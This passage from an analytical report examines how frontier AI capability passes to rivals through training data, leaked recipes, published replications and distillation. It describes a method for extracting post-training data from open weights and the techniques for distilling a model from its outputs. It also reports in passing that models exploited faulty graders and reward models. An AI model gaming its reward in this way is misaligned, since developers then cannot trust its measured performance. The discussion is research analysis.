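The last row shows how much the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12 gives 44, but the 2025 recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair (1.57-fold a year for six years). At this scale, a rival that already had the 2025 data would have reduced the compute it needed by only about a fifth by obtaining the 2025 recipe. A rival that had the recipe but still used the 2019 data would have reduced it by about three quarters by obtaining the 2025 data.

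Most of these datasets are selections from the same public crawl of the web, so much of the gain comes from knowing which pages to keep. A rival would mainly need to copy that knowledge, which is far smaller than the dataset. It may also lose its value quickly. Patel and Han report an observation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by training on different selections and comparing the results. If so, a rival with good research agents might soon match a secret filter without stealing it.

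There are good reasons not to apply the factor of 12 to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so bad text harms them more, and a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The result also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because most of the test questions are about ordinary English prose. Some of the most useful architectural changes keep large runs from failing rather than save compute, and experiments with small models cannot measure that benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says only that most progress in training efficiency "might" come from better data.

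None of this measures the value of a leading developer's private data. Patel and Han did not test text written by hired experts, material from new sources, or datasets generated by a teacher model.

### Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

RL data consist of tasks, each with an instruction and a grader, and environments where the model attempts them, such as a code repository or a copy of a business application. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain drew on interviews and messages with 18 people who build or use such environments. They report that typical tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000.

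They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. At that rate, a rival that got the tasks for free would save between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of tasks and compute. It might save more in time, since the people interviewed considered quality control the main bottleneck. A faulty grader can reward a model for cheating, and finding such faults takes many rounds of testing.

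A rival with a weaker model might gain little from tasks designed for a stronger one. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task and provide no training signal if all of them fail. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. The rival could instead use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded solutions, if it had them. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to prefer SFT because it is much easier to set up than large-scale RL.

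There is less public experimental evidence on RL tasks than on pretraining text, though developers run such experiments privately. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes model developers that test purchased data by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Outsiders mostly have to infer the data's value from prices.

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks the vendor may also sell to others. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) takes this as evidence that exclusive data give a developer an advantage. The premium is weak evidence of how much the data improve a model, because a vendor that could have sold the same tasks to four or five customers would need to charge about that much to make up for the lost sales.

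Dagher wants the US government to ban sales of custom training data to Chinese developers. He cites reports that the six largest Chinese developers together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies, an average of about $83 million each. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. Dagher also quotes SemiAnalysis, which believes that environments from the American company Surge AI "played a huge part" in the abilities of Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. This informed opinion does not separate the effect of the environments from that of other changes to the models.

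Chinese developers may also become less dependent on American suppliers. The researcher Nathan Lambert found "almost no data industry" in China when he visited its leading developers in spring 2026, according to Dagher. By November, investors were competing for stakes in Chinese data companies, and one, UniPat, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion. Huxiu's article puts the Chinese investment wave six months to a year behind the American one. If data quality keeps pace with investment, a ban on American sales might delay Chinese developers by no more than a year.

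### Recovering training data from published weights

A developer that publishes its weights also gives away part of its post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. Developers usually introduce this marker in post-training. The model wrote a question and then answered it, and many of the results closely resembled its training examples.

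The researchers needed models with public post-training data to check whether the models' output matched it. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and used a second model to find the training example closest in meaning to each. Ordinary text matching would have missed at least 90% of the recovered examples, such as multiple-choice questions in which the model had changed the incorrect options.

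To test whether the recovered data were useful, the researchers trained the smaller OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. It averaged 49.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for the same model after SFT on the original data. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on arithmetic (78.5% versus 73.8%) but lower on a test of following precise instructions (50.3% versus 66.2%).

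RL data leaked too, which is more surprising because RL does not train a model to reproduce its questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, extracted the same number of new problems from the trained model, and used those to train a fresh copy of the base model. The two trained models performed comparably on four mathematics benchmarks.

Both experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 to clean the extracted data, so some of the quality may come from Gemini. The comparison of averages also omits OLMo 2 7B's score before SFT, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gain the extracted data recovered. A rival with the weights can already run the finished model, so the extracted data help it mainly if it wants to train a different base model, perhaps a better one of its own.

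The method works only if the user controls the exact text that enters the model, which services such as ChatGPT normally prevent. A model can repeat short texts such as a mathematics problem and its answer, but the method is unlikely to recover a complete RL environment such as a replica of Slack, because that is software that runs outside the model.

### Contractors that serve several developers

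Data can also leak before training starts, because developers buy much of it from companies that work for their rivals. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some developers also use many suppliers at once. The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many data start-ups and that its individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts, whereas a central team manages suppliers at OpenAI. Anthropic's arrangement probably makes it harder to keep track of who knows what.

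A contractor can use what it learned from one customer to help another without handing over the first customer's dataset. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes vendors that develop grading rules on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use the same methods to produce standard packages for several buyers. The rules record what a leading developer counts as good work, which may have taken it a long time to decide. Buyers benefit from those decisions even if every task in the package is new.

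Orders can also reveal a developer's plans. A request for thousands of accounting tasks indicates that the next model will be good at accounting, or that the current one is bad at it. Barber and Denain list confidentiality as one reason developers build more environments themselves. In June 2025, after Meta invested in the data company Scale AI, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave Scale because rival developers feared leaks, according to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. According to the encyclopedia article *Surge AI*, two documents leaked from that company the following month: guidelines on training and safety, and a list of websites that contractors could or could not use when training Anthropic's models.

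Training-data vendors openly disagree about selling to Chinese developers. In *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Osawa reports that Mercor is planning an office in Asia and wants Chinese developers as clients. The founders of its competitors Micro1 and Scale AI have criticised its sales to Chinese customers, while Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) writes for Scale that the company refuses such business and that training data show where American capabilities are headed. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument, but training data could plausibly reveal developers' plans.

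Mercor also suffered the best-known breach at a data contractor. In spring 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services, and Mercor confirmed that the attack affected it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

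Workers have since filed at least seven class-action lawsuits. According to Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, the workers say the breach exposed material including recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Screenshots taken during a project could show a customer's instructions and tasks, but the allegations concern personal data. The public evidence therefore shows a serious breach at a company that several leading developers relied on, but not that any rival gained training data from it. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor did lose Meta as a customer.

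## Attempts to rebuild models from published information

Developers rarely publish their best training data, but they have often published all or part of a training recipe. The results other developers get by following these recipes indicate how much capability a written description transfers. Rivals have also matched models whose developers kept the method secret, which suggests that merely knowing something is possible can help.

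### From GPT-3 to OPT-175B

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but withheld the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies from 2022, traces how similar models spread. It counts a model as a replication if a developer trains it from scratch with the same architecture and its benchmark results differ from the original's by no more than 2%. The first known replication was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. The table gives the study's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

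| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent about an eighth as much on compute as OpenAI had. Most of the saving probably came from hardware, since Meta's A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s. In the meantime, other developers had also published methods and software for training very large models.

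Rethink Priorities considers compute the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. Data and algorithmic insights mattered much less, because the raw training text would have cost only about $660,000 and most of the insights were public, though for two years very few developers could use them.

Money could make up for some missing skill. Rethink Priorities estimates that only the top three to seven AI developers could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, because a project that cheap needed very efficient training, few failed runs and direct access to chips. With about $10 million, a team of four could have done it if they had two years of combined full-time experience training models of at least a billion parameters. These estimates come from a simple model and a good deal of judgement. The only other explicit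 attempt in the study, by the independent research collective EleutherAI, did not succeed, getting only as far as a 20-billion-parameter model trained with about a third of GPT-3's compute.

Some developers caught up much faster without copying GPT-3 exactly. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they were held back because they had not realised how useful such models were, or how predictably the models improved with scale. The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped up imitation most, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools.

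Even so, publication may have saved the strongest followers only a few months. The study estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have made one of these discoveries in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. OpenAI published both its method and its results, so it is unclear from this case how much time each saved.

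### Matching o1 without its method

OpenAI's o1 comes closer to separating them. Its first version, released in September 2024, showed that a model could do much better at mathematics and programming by writing a long reasoning trace before answering, but OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares it with the December 2024 version of o1.

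| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 at solving mathematics and programming problems, the skill OpenAI had demonstrated, but had far less factual knowledge. A demonstration could not supply that knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining. DeepSeek's V3, built on the same base model as R1, scored only 24.9% on SimpleQA.

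Other developers could learn from o1 that long reasoning traces were worth pursuing, but they still had to find a way to train models to produce them. DeepSeek tried at least two methods that failed. One used a separate model to score each step of the reasoning and rewarded the model being trained according to those scores. The team found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, used in the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations before choosing one. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

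A rival with OpenAI's actual recipe could presumably have skipped these failed attempts, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much time that would have saved. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's report places the failures early in the project but does not say when they happened relative to its first successful experiment. By publishing them, DeepSeek may have saved later developers from repeating them, although it warns that its failures do not prove the approaches unworkable.

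The four months are also an imperfect measure of what DeepSeek gained from seeing o1. Its researchers had introduced R1's RL algorithm in February 2024, well before o1 came out, so they might have built a reasoning model anyway. Alibaba was making progress too, with its 2024 model QwQ-32B-Preview scoring 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini, the smaller version of o1. The dates also don't rule out that DeepSeek benefited from the outputs of OpenAI's models, which were commercially available throughout.

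DeepSeek could move quickly partly because it already had a strong base model, which is expensive to train. DeepSeek estimates that the RL and fine-tuning runs used 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes the pretraining of V3 and the earlier experiments on a smaller model. DeepMind was in a similar position when GPT-3 appeared. In both cases, a demonstration helped a developer that already had most of what it needed. It would have been far less useful to a developer without a base model or the chips to train one.

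### The recipe that DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training in some detail. In an initial experiment called R1-Zero, the team trained the V3 base model by RL without any example answers. They used a fixed template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward came from two simple rules, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format, so no second model had to judge the text.

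The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To prevent abrupt changes, a rule called clipping removes the reward for further movement once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Another term, with weight β, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The January 2025 paper included ε and β in its formula but did not give their values.

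R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the 74.4% of the first o1. Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long, readable examples of reasoning.
2. It applied the same kind of RL as in R1-Zero, with an added reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance but made the traces easier to read.
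3. It sampled several answers to each question from the resulting model and kept only correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the team added about 200,000 on writing, facts and other subjects. It then went back to the original base model and fine-tuned that on the whole set.
4. A final round of RL used the rule-based rewards for reasoning and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

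### What replicators had to find out

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the model's results. It notes that DeepSeek had not released its training data or its settings for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Other developers replaced the data quickly. The survey lists 16 public RL datasets, with between 1,000 and 773,000 problems each. Most cover mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly developers could replace data in subjects that require expert judgement.

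The missing settings caused more trouble. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model to which DeepSeek had also applied its RL method. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on AIME 2024, but their plain implementation of GRPO reached only 30%. They then raised the score to 50% with five changes, which the paper groups into four techniques because two concern the length of answers.

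| Change, in the order added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The length changes fix a fault in the reward. An RL run must set a maximum answer length, and a simple implementation marks any answer that exceeds it as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first excluded such answers from training. They then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. This discourages rambling without treating a long solution as a mistake.

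The clipping change keeps the model's answers varied. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token already at 0.9 has no effective limit. Common choices soon displace rare ones and the model stops trying new approaches, a problem called entropy collapse. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 but kept the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it would have let rare tokens disappear. The K2 Team solved the same problem in a different way.

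Plain GRPO also gives each answer equal weight regardless of length, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model learns too little from long, good solutions, and training barely discourages long stretches of repetition or gibberish. Weighting every token equally added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

The last change, dynamic sampling, brought the largest gain. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are useless for RL, because every advantage is zero. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will solve it 16 times in a row in 44% of cases, so a growing part of each batch is wasted as training proceeds. Yu and colleagues kept drawing questions until the batch contained only questions with mixed results.

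The individual gains are less certain than the table suggests. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and although the team averaged 32 attempts at each, a second training run might have scored differently. The size of each gain also depends on which changes came before it.

The gap between 30% and 47% also does not prove that DeepSeek had used these techniques and concealed them. DeepSeek gives the settings of its Qwen run in appendices that it added later. It allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, so fewer would have hit the limit. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so that the penalty for drifting would not hold back a long run. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty to deal with the same problem. Each of these details takes a sentence to explain, but without them a replicator would have had to work out for itself what was going wrong.

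In the appendices, DeepSeek compared GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, on a mathematics test. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but nearly as well when λ was 1.0. A developer that knew only the name of the algorithm might have left λ at the default and given up on PPO.

ByteDance and its partners nevertheless closed the gap about two months after DeepSeek's paper, so the omissions did not delay a well-resourced team for long. Their run needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. Both runs used 512 answers per step, but dynamic sampling generates extra answers and discards them, so the team probably saved less than half the compute. The team published its code and 17,000 problems along with the method, and the fixes have stayed useful. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which proposes a refinement of dynamic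 sampling, sets out the same four techniques 17 months later.

A score of 50% is still far below R1's 79.8%. Size explains part of the gap, since R1 has 671 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 32 billion. But the same Qwen model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. For a developer with a model of this size, the RL recipe helped much less than access to a finished reasoning model.

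### A controlled test of written descriptions

Replicators differ in skill and resources, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of what they read. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the same task with different descriptions. The task came from a public competition to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes through a series of published records.

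The researchers turned 19 of these improvements into tasks. An agent received the code of the previous record and had to match the speed of the next one, with no hint, with pseudocode, with a description in prose, or with a short paper. If the old code took *t*₀ minutes, the new record *t*₁ and the agent's version *t*, the share of the speed-up recovered was:

(*t*₀ − *t*) / (*t*₀ − *t*₁)

An agent that reached nine minutes when the record had fallen from ten to eight would recover 50% of the improvement. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% on average. The table shows the results with hints, as ranges across five ways of organising the agent's attempts.

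| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

OpenAI's o3-mini recovered roughly twice as much with pseudocode as with either kind of prose. Adding both kinds of prose to the pseudocode raised its result to 46% under one way of organising the attempts but lowered it under the other four. DeepSeek-R1 did poorly with any single hint and much better with all three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly depended on the format. No format was best for every agent, so the value of a leaked document probably depends on its reader as well as its level of detail.

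More information could also make results worse. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues supplied an explanation with usage examples, the share of that speed-up that o3-mini reproduced fell from 10% to 6%, and R1's share fell from 9% to 7%.

The agents struggled most when they had to build on their own work. In a separate test, o3-mini received all the hints but started each task from the code it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the correct code instead. The steps of a training recipe also depend on one another, so a rival could understand each step reasonably well and still fail to rebuild the whole recipe.

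These agents date from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the percentages probably understate considerably what a rival with a good agent could do with a written recipe today. However, some of the records may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the tasks easier in that respect than following a leaked recipe. Even so, agents given identical hints differed widely in their results, which supports what the history of GPT-3 suggests, that a description transfers more capability to a more skilled recipient.

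### Failed, secret and assisted replications

The known replications are not a representative sample. Developers seldom announce failed attempts to copy a model, which makes recipes look easier to follow than they are. EleutherAI's attempt is an exception because the group worked in public. Secret successes make recipes look harder to follow. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months, so anyone who dated DeepMind's progress by its publications would have thought it took much longer to catch up than it did. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

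Test scores can also make a replica look closer to the original than it is if its training data includes test questions. Zhang and colleagues report that one replication team found questions from MATH-500, a common mathematics test, in several of the public training sets. Of the projects whose fine-tuning data the survey describes, only two report properly removing test questions.

Most of the R1 replications also had help that a paper alone would not have provided. Many of the fine-tuning datasets contain reasoning traces generated by R1, so models trained on them benefited from its outputs as well as its recipe. Of the 15 RL replications in the survey's comparison, ten started from Qwen2.5 weights and three from small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. These projects show how much a post-training recipe helps someone who can download a good base model, which is much easier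 than pretraining one. Xiaomi did pretrain its own base model for MiMo-7B, but it has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as R1.

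## Laboratory experiments on distillation

The R1 replications mixed the effects of R1's outputs with those of its published recipe. A researcher can separate the two in an experiment by training one copy of a model on a teacher's outputs and another copy without them.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picking one token, and repeating. A student model can learn from all of the teacher's probabilities or only from the tokens the teacher picked.

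Let *p*ₜ(*v*) be the probability that the student gives to token *v* at position *t*, after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens, and let *q*ₜ(*v*) be the teacher's probability for the same token. If the teacher wrote the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, a developer that has only this text trains the student to minimise the cross-entropy:

*L*(text) = −Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

This loss is small when the student gives a high probability to every token the teacher wrote. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally uses the same loss. A developer that also has the teacher's probabilities can match the two sets directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, do this with a measure called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

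*L*(match) = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) × log(*p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*))

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is zero when student and teacher assign the same probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, while the student gives them 45%, 35% and 20%. If the teacher generates the first token, training on the text makes that token more likely and both of the others less likely, even though the teacher gave the second one a probability of 39%. The matching loss is 0.43. The third token adds 0.60 and the other two subtract 0.17, so training mainly lowers the student's probability for the token that the teacher almost rules out. A student can learn the same thing from text, but it needs many more examples.

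With both methods, the student may train only on text that the teacher wrote. When it later generates text on its own, it may make a mistake that never appeared in its training text and fail to recover. To prevent this, a developer can have the student generate its own attempt, compute the teacher's probabilities at each position in it, and train the student to match them.

An ordinary API, the interface that connects customers' software to a model, returns only text. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), token probabilities used to be widely available, but many providers restricted them because outsiders could use them to extract parts of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also replace the full reasoning traces of some models with summaries. A customer can therefore train a student on text or ask the teacher to grade the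 student's attempts in words, but a grade carries much less information than a probability for every token. A rival that holds the teacher's weights can use all three methods.

### How much the probabilities add

Li and colleagues tested matching on four sizes of Qwen3, each with the next larger model as its teacher. They trained the students on school arithmetic problems and tested them on 581 olympiad problems. The table gives each teacher's score before any distillation.

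| Student | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 21.2% | 25.5% | 36.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 36.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 48.0% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 8 billion | 14 billion | 49.9% | 48.9% | Not given |

The gain was smaller for larger students. In programming, it also fell, from 3.7 points to 0.6, although 0.6 points is a single problem on that test. Li and colleagues attribute this to larger students' existing ability. When given the first part of a correct solution and left to finish it, the smallest student succeeded 71% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter student 92%, which left less for the teacher's probabilities to correct.

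The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that the 4-billion-parameter student had little to gain by any method. Its teacher scored only 2 points higher than it did, whereas the smallest student's teacher scored almost 16 points higher. The researchers also updated only a small set of added weights in the two larger students, and ran each experiment once. The result is therefore weak evidence about a rival with a large student and a much stronger teacher. In a separate comparison of the two losses, matching the teacher's probabilities beat training on its text by 9 points when the student could easily continue the teacher's solutions and by 16 when it could not. Text-only access does seem to make a student somewhat worse, but the students trained on R1's outputs did well without probabilities.

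### R1's students

DeepSeek trained six open-weight models on the 800,000 examples it had assembled while building R1. It used only supervised fine-tuning on text. The table compares the four fine-tuned models based on Qwen2.5 with R1 and with two well-known 2024 models that did not write long reasoning traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
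| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |

The largest of these students came within three points of R1 on MATH-500 and seven on AIME, but was about nine points behind in science and programming. The smallest beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored lower on the science and programming tests. DeepSeek built the two smallest students from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, so their mathematics scores probably overstate the effect of distillation a little.

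A 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 70.0% on AIME and 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the Qwen student with less than half as many parameters. The quality of the base model evidently matters as well as its size.

This training took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek made two or three passes through them. The usual approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 2 × 10²¹ operations for the 32-billion-parameter student, roughly a two-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. This figure excludes the pretraining of the base model, which Alibaba had paid for before giving the model away.

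### Distillation compared with RL

DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps to test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

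At 512 answers per step, the RL model trained on more than five million of its own attempts, but it performed much worse than the model trained on 800,000 examples from R1. The improved method in *DAPO* did not close the gap on AIME, where it reached only 50%.

Distillation with a small set of examples can outperform RL. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), training a 32-billion-parameter base model on 920 examples from R1 raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 61.2%, while three RL-trained versions of the same base model scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. The training questions came from earlier years of the same competition, so the distilled model had trained on similar problems. It also did better on HMMT, a different competition, scoring 34.6% against 20.9% for the best RL model.

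*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a distilled model scored lower than the DAPO model of the same size, averaging 91.4% against 93.6% on three mathematics tests. Both scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. On AIME, which is better evidence about hard problems, the distilled models score clearly higher.

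These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher, which acquired its skill through RL. Distillation gave the students the results of that training without the expense of repeating it. DeepSeek expects adding RL after distillation to improve the students substantially, so a follower could use both. It also concludes that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

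### From copying style to copying reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave researchers good reason to doubt that a model's outputs could transfer much ability. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but on tasks that the training data did not cover well, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge, and the researchers concluded that developers would do better to improve their base models.

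Reasoning traces changed this for problems that a model can solve in steps. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) credit models that show users their long traces, such as Gemini, QwQ and R1, with making it possible to train small reasoning models this way. Besides the answer, a trace shows the student model how to divide a problem, check a step and abandon an approach that is not working. The training data also grew, from at most 150 million tokens in the 2023 experiments to about 4 billion for R1's students, so traces may not explain all of the change.

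Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured the value of traces directly in *The Distillation Game*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, on questions with final answers only, and then on the same kind of questions with traces from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
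|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces greatly improved scores on GSM8K but added one to five points on MATH. The model's GSM8K score of under 1% before this training looks too low to reflect its real ability. It may have failed to give answers in the required format, in which case some of the improvement came from learning the format. MATH was probably too hard for a 3-billion-parameter model to learn from about 5,000 examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 83.9% on the related MATH-500, but it was trained on far more examples and started from a base model specialised in mathematics.

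Allouah and colleagues describe the commercial models' traces as summaries, so hiding the full reasoning did not stop the student from learning. In the main experiments, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH when trained on full traces from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which anyone can download. For a student this small, the newest commercial models had no clear advantage over a free teacher. A much larger student could probably make more use of a stronger teacher.

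The number of traces a student needs depends on the student and the task. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares students trained on about 1,000 selected traces with DeepSeek's students. At 32 billion parameters, the student trained on the small set scored 87.0% on MATH, compared with 91.4% for DeepSeek's student, and the two were level on GPQA. The gap was much larger on AIME, at 36.7% against 83.3%. The 83.3% is 11 points above DeepSeek's own measurement of the same student, which shows how noisy a 30-question test can be. At 1.5 billion parameters, the student trained on the small set scored only 42.6% on MATH, about half the score of DeepSeek's student.

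A provider would have trouble noticing a thousand requests among its ordinary traffic, but 800,000 requests leave much more evidence. A small number of requests seems best used to improve a strong base model in a narrow area, as the 920 competition problems did. A rival that wants broad ability from a weaker base model needs far more requests.

### Choosing the teacher and the questions

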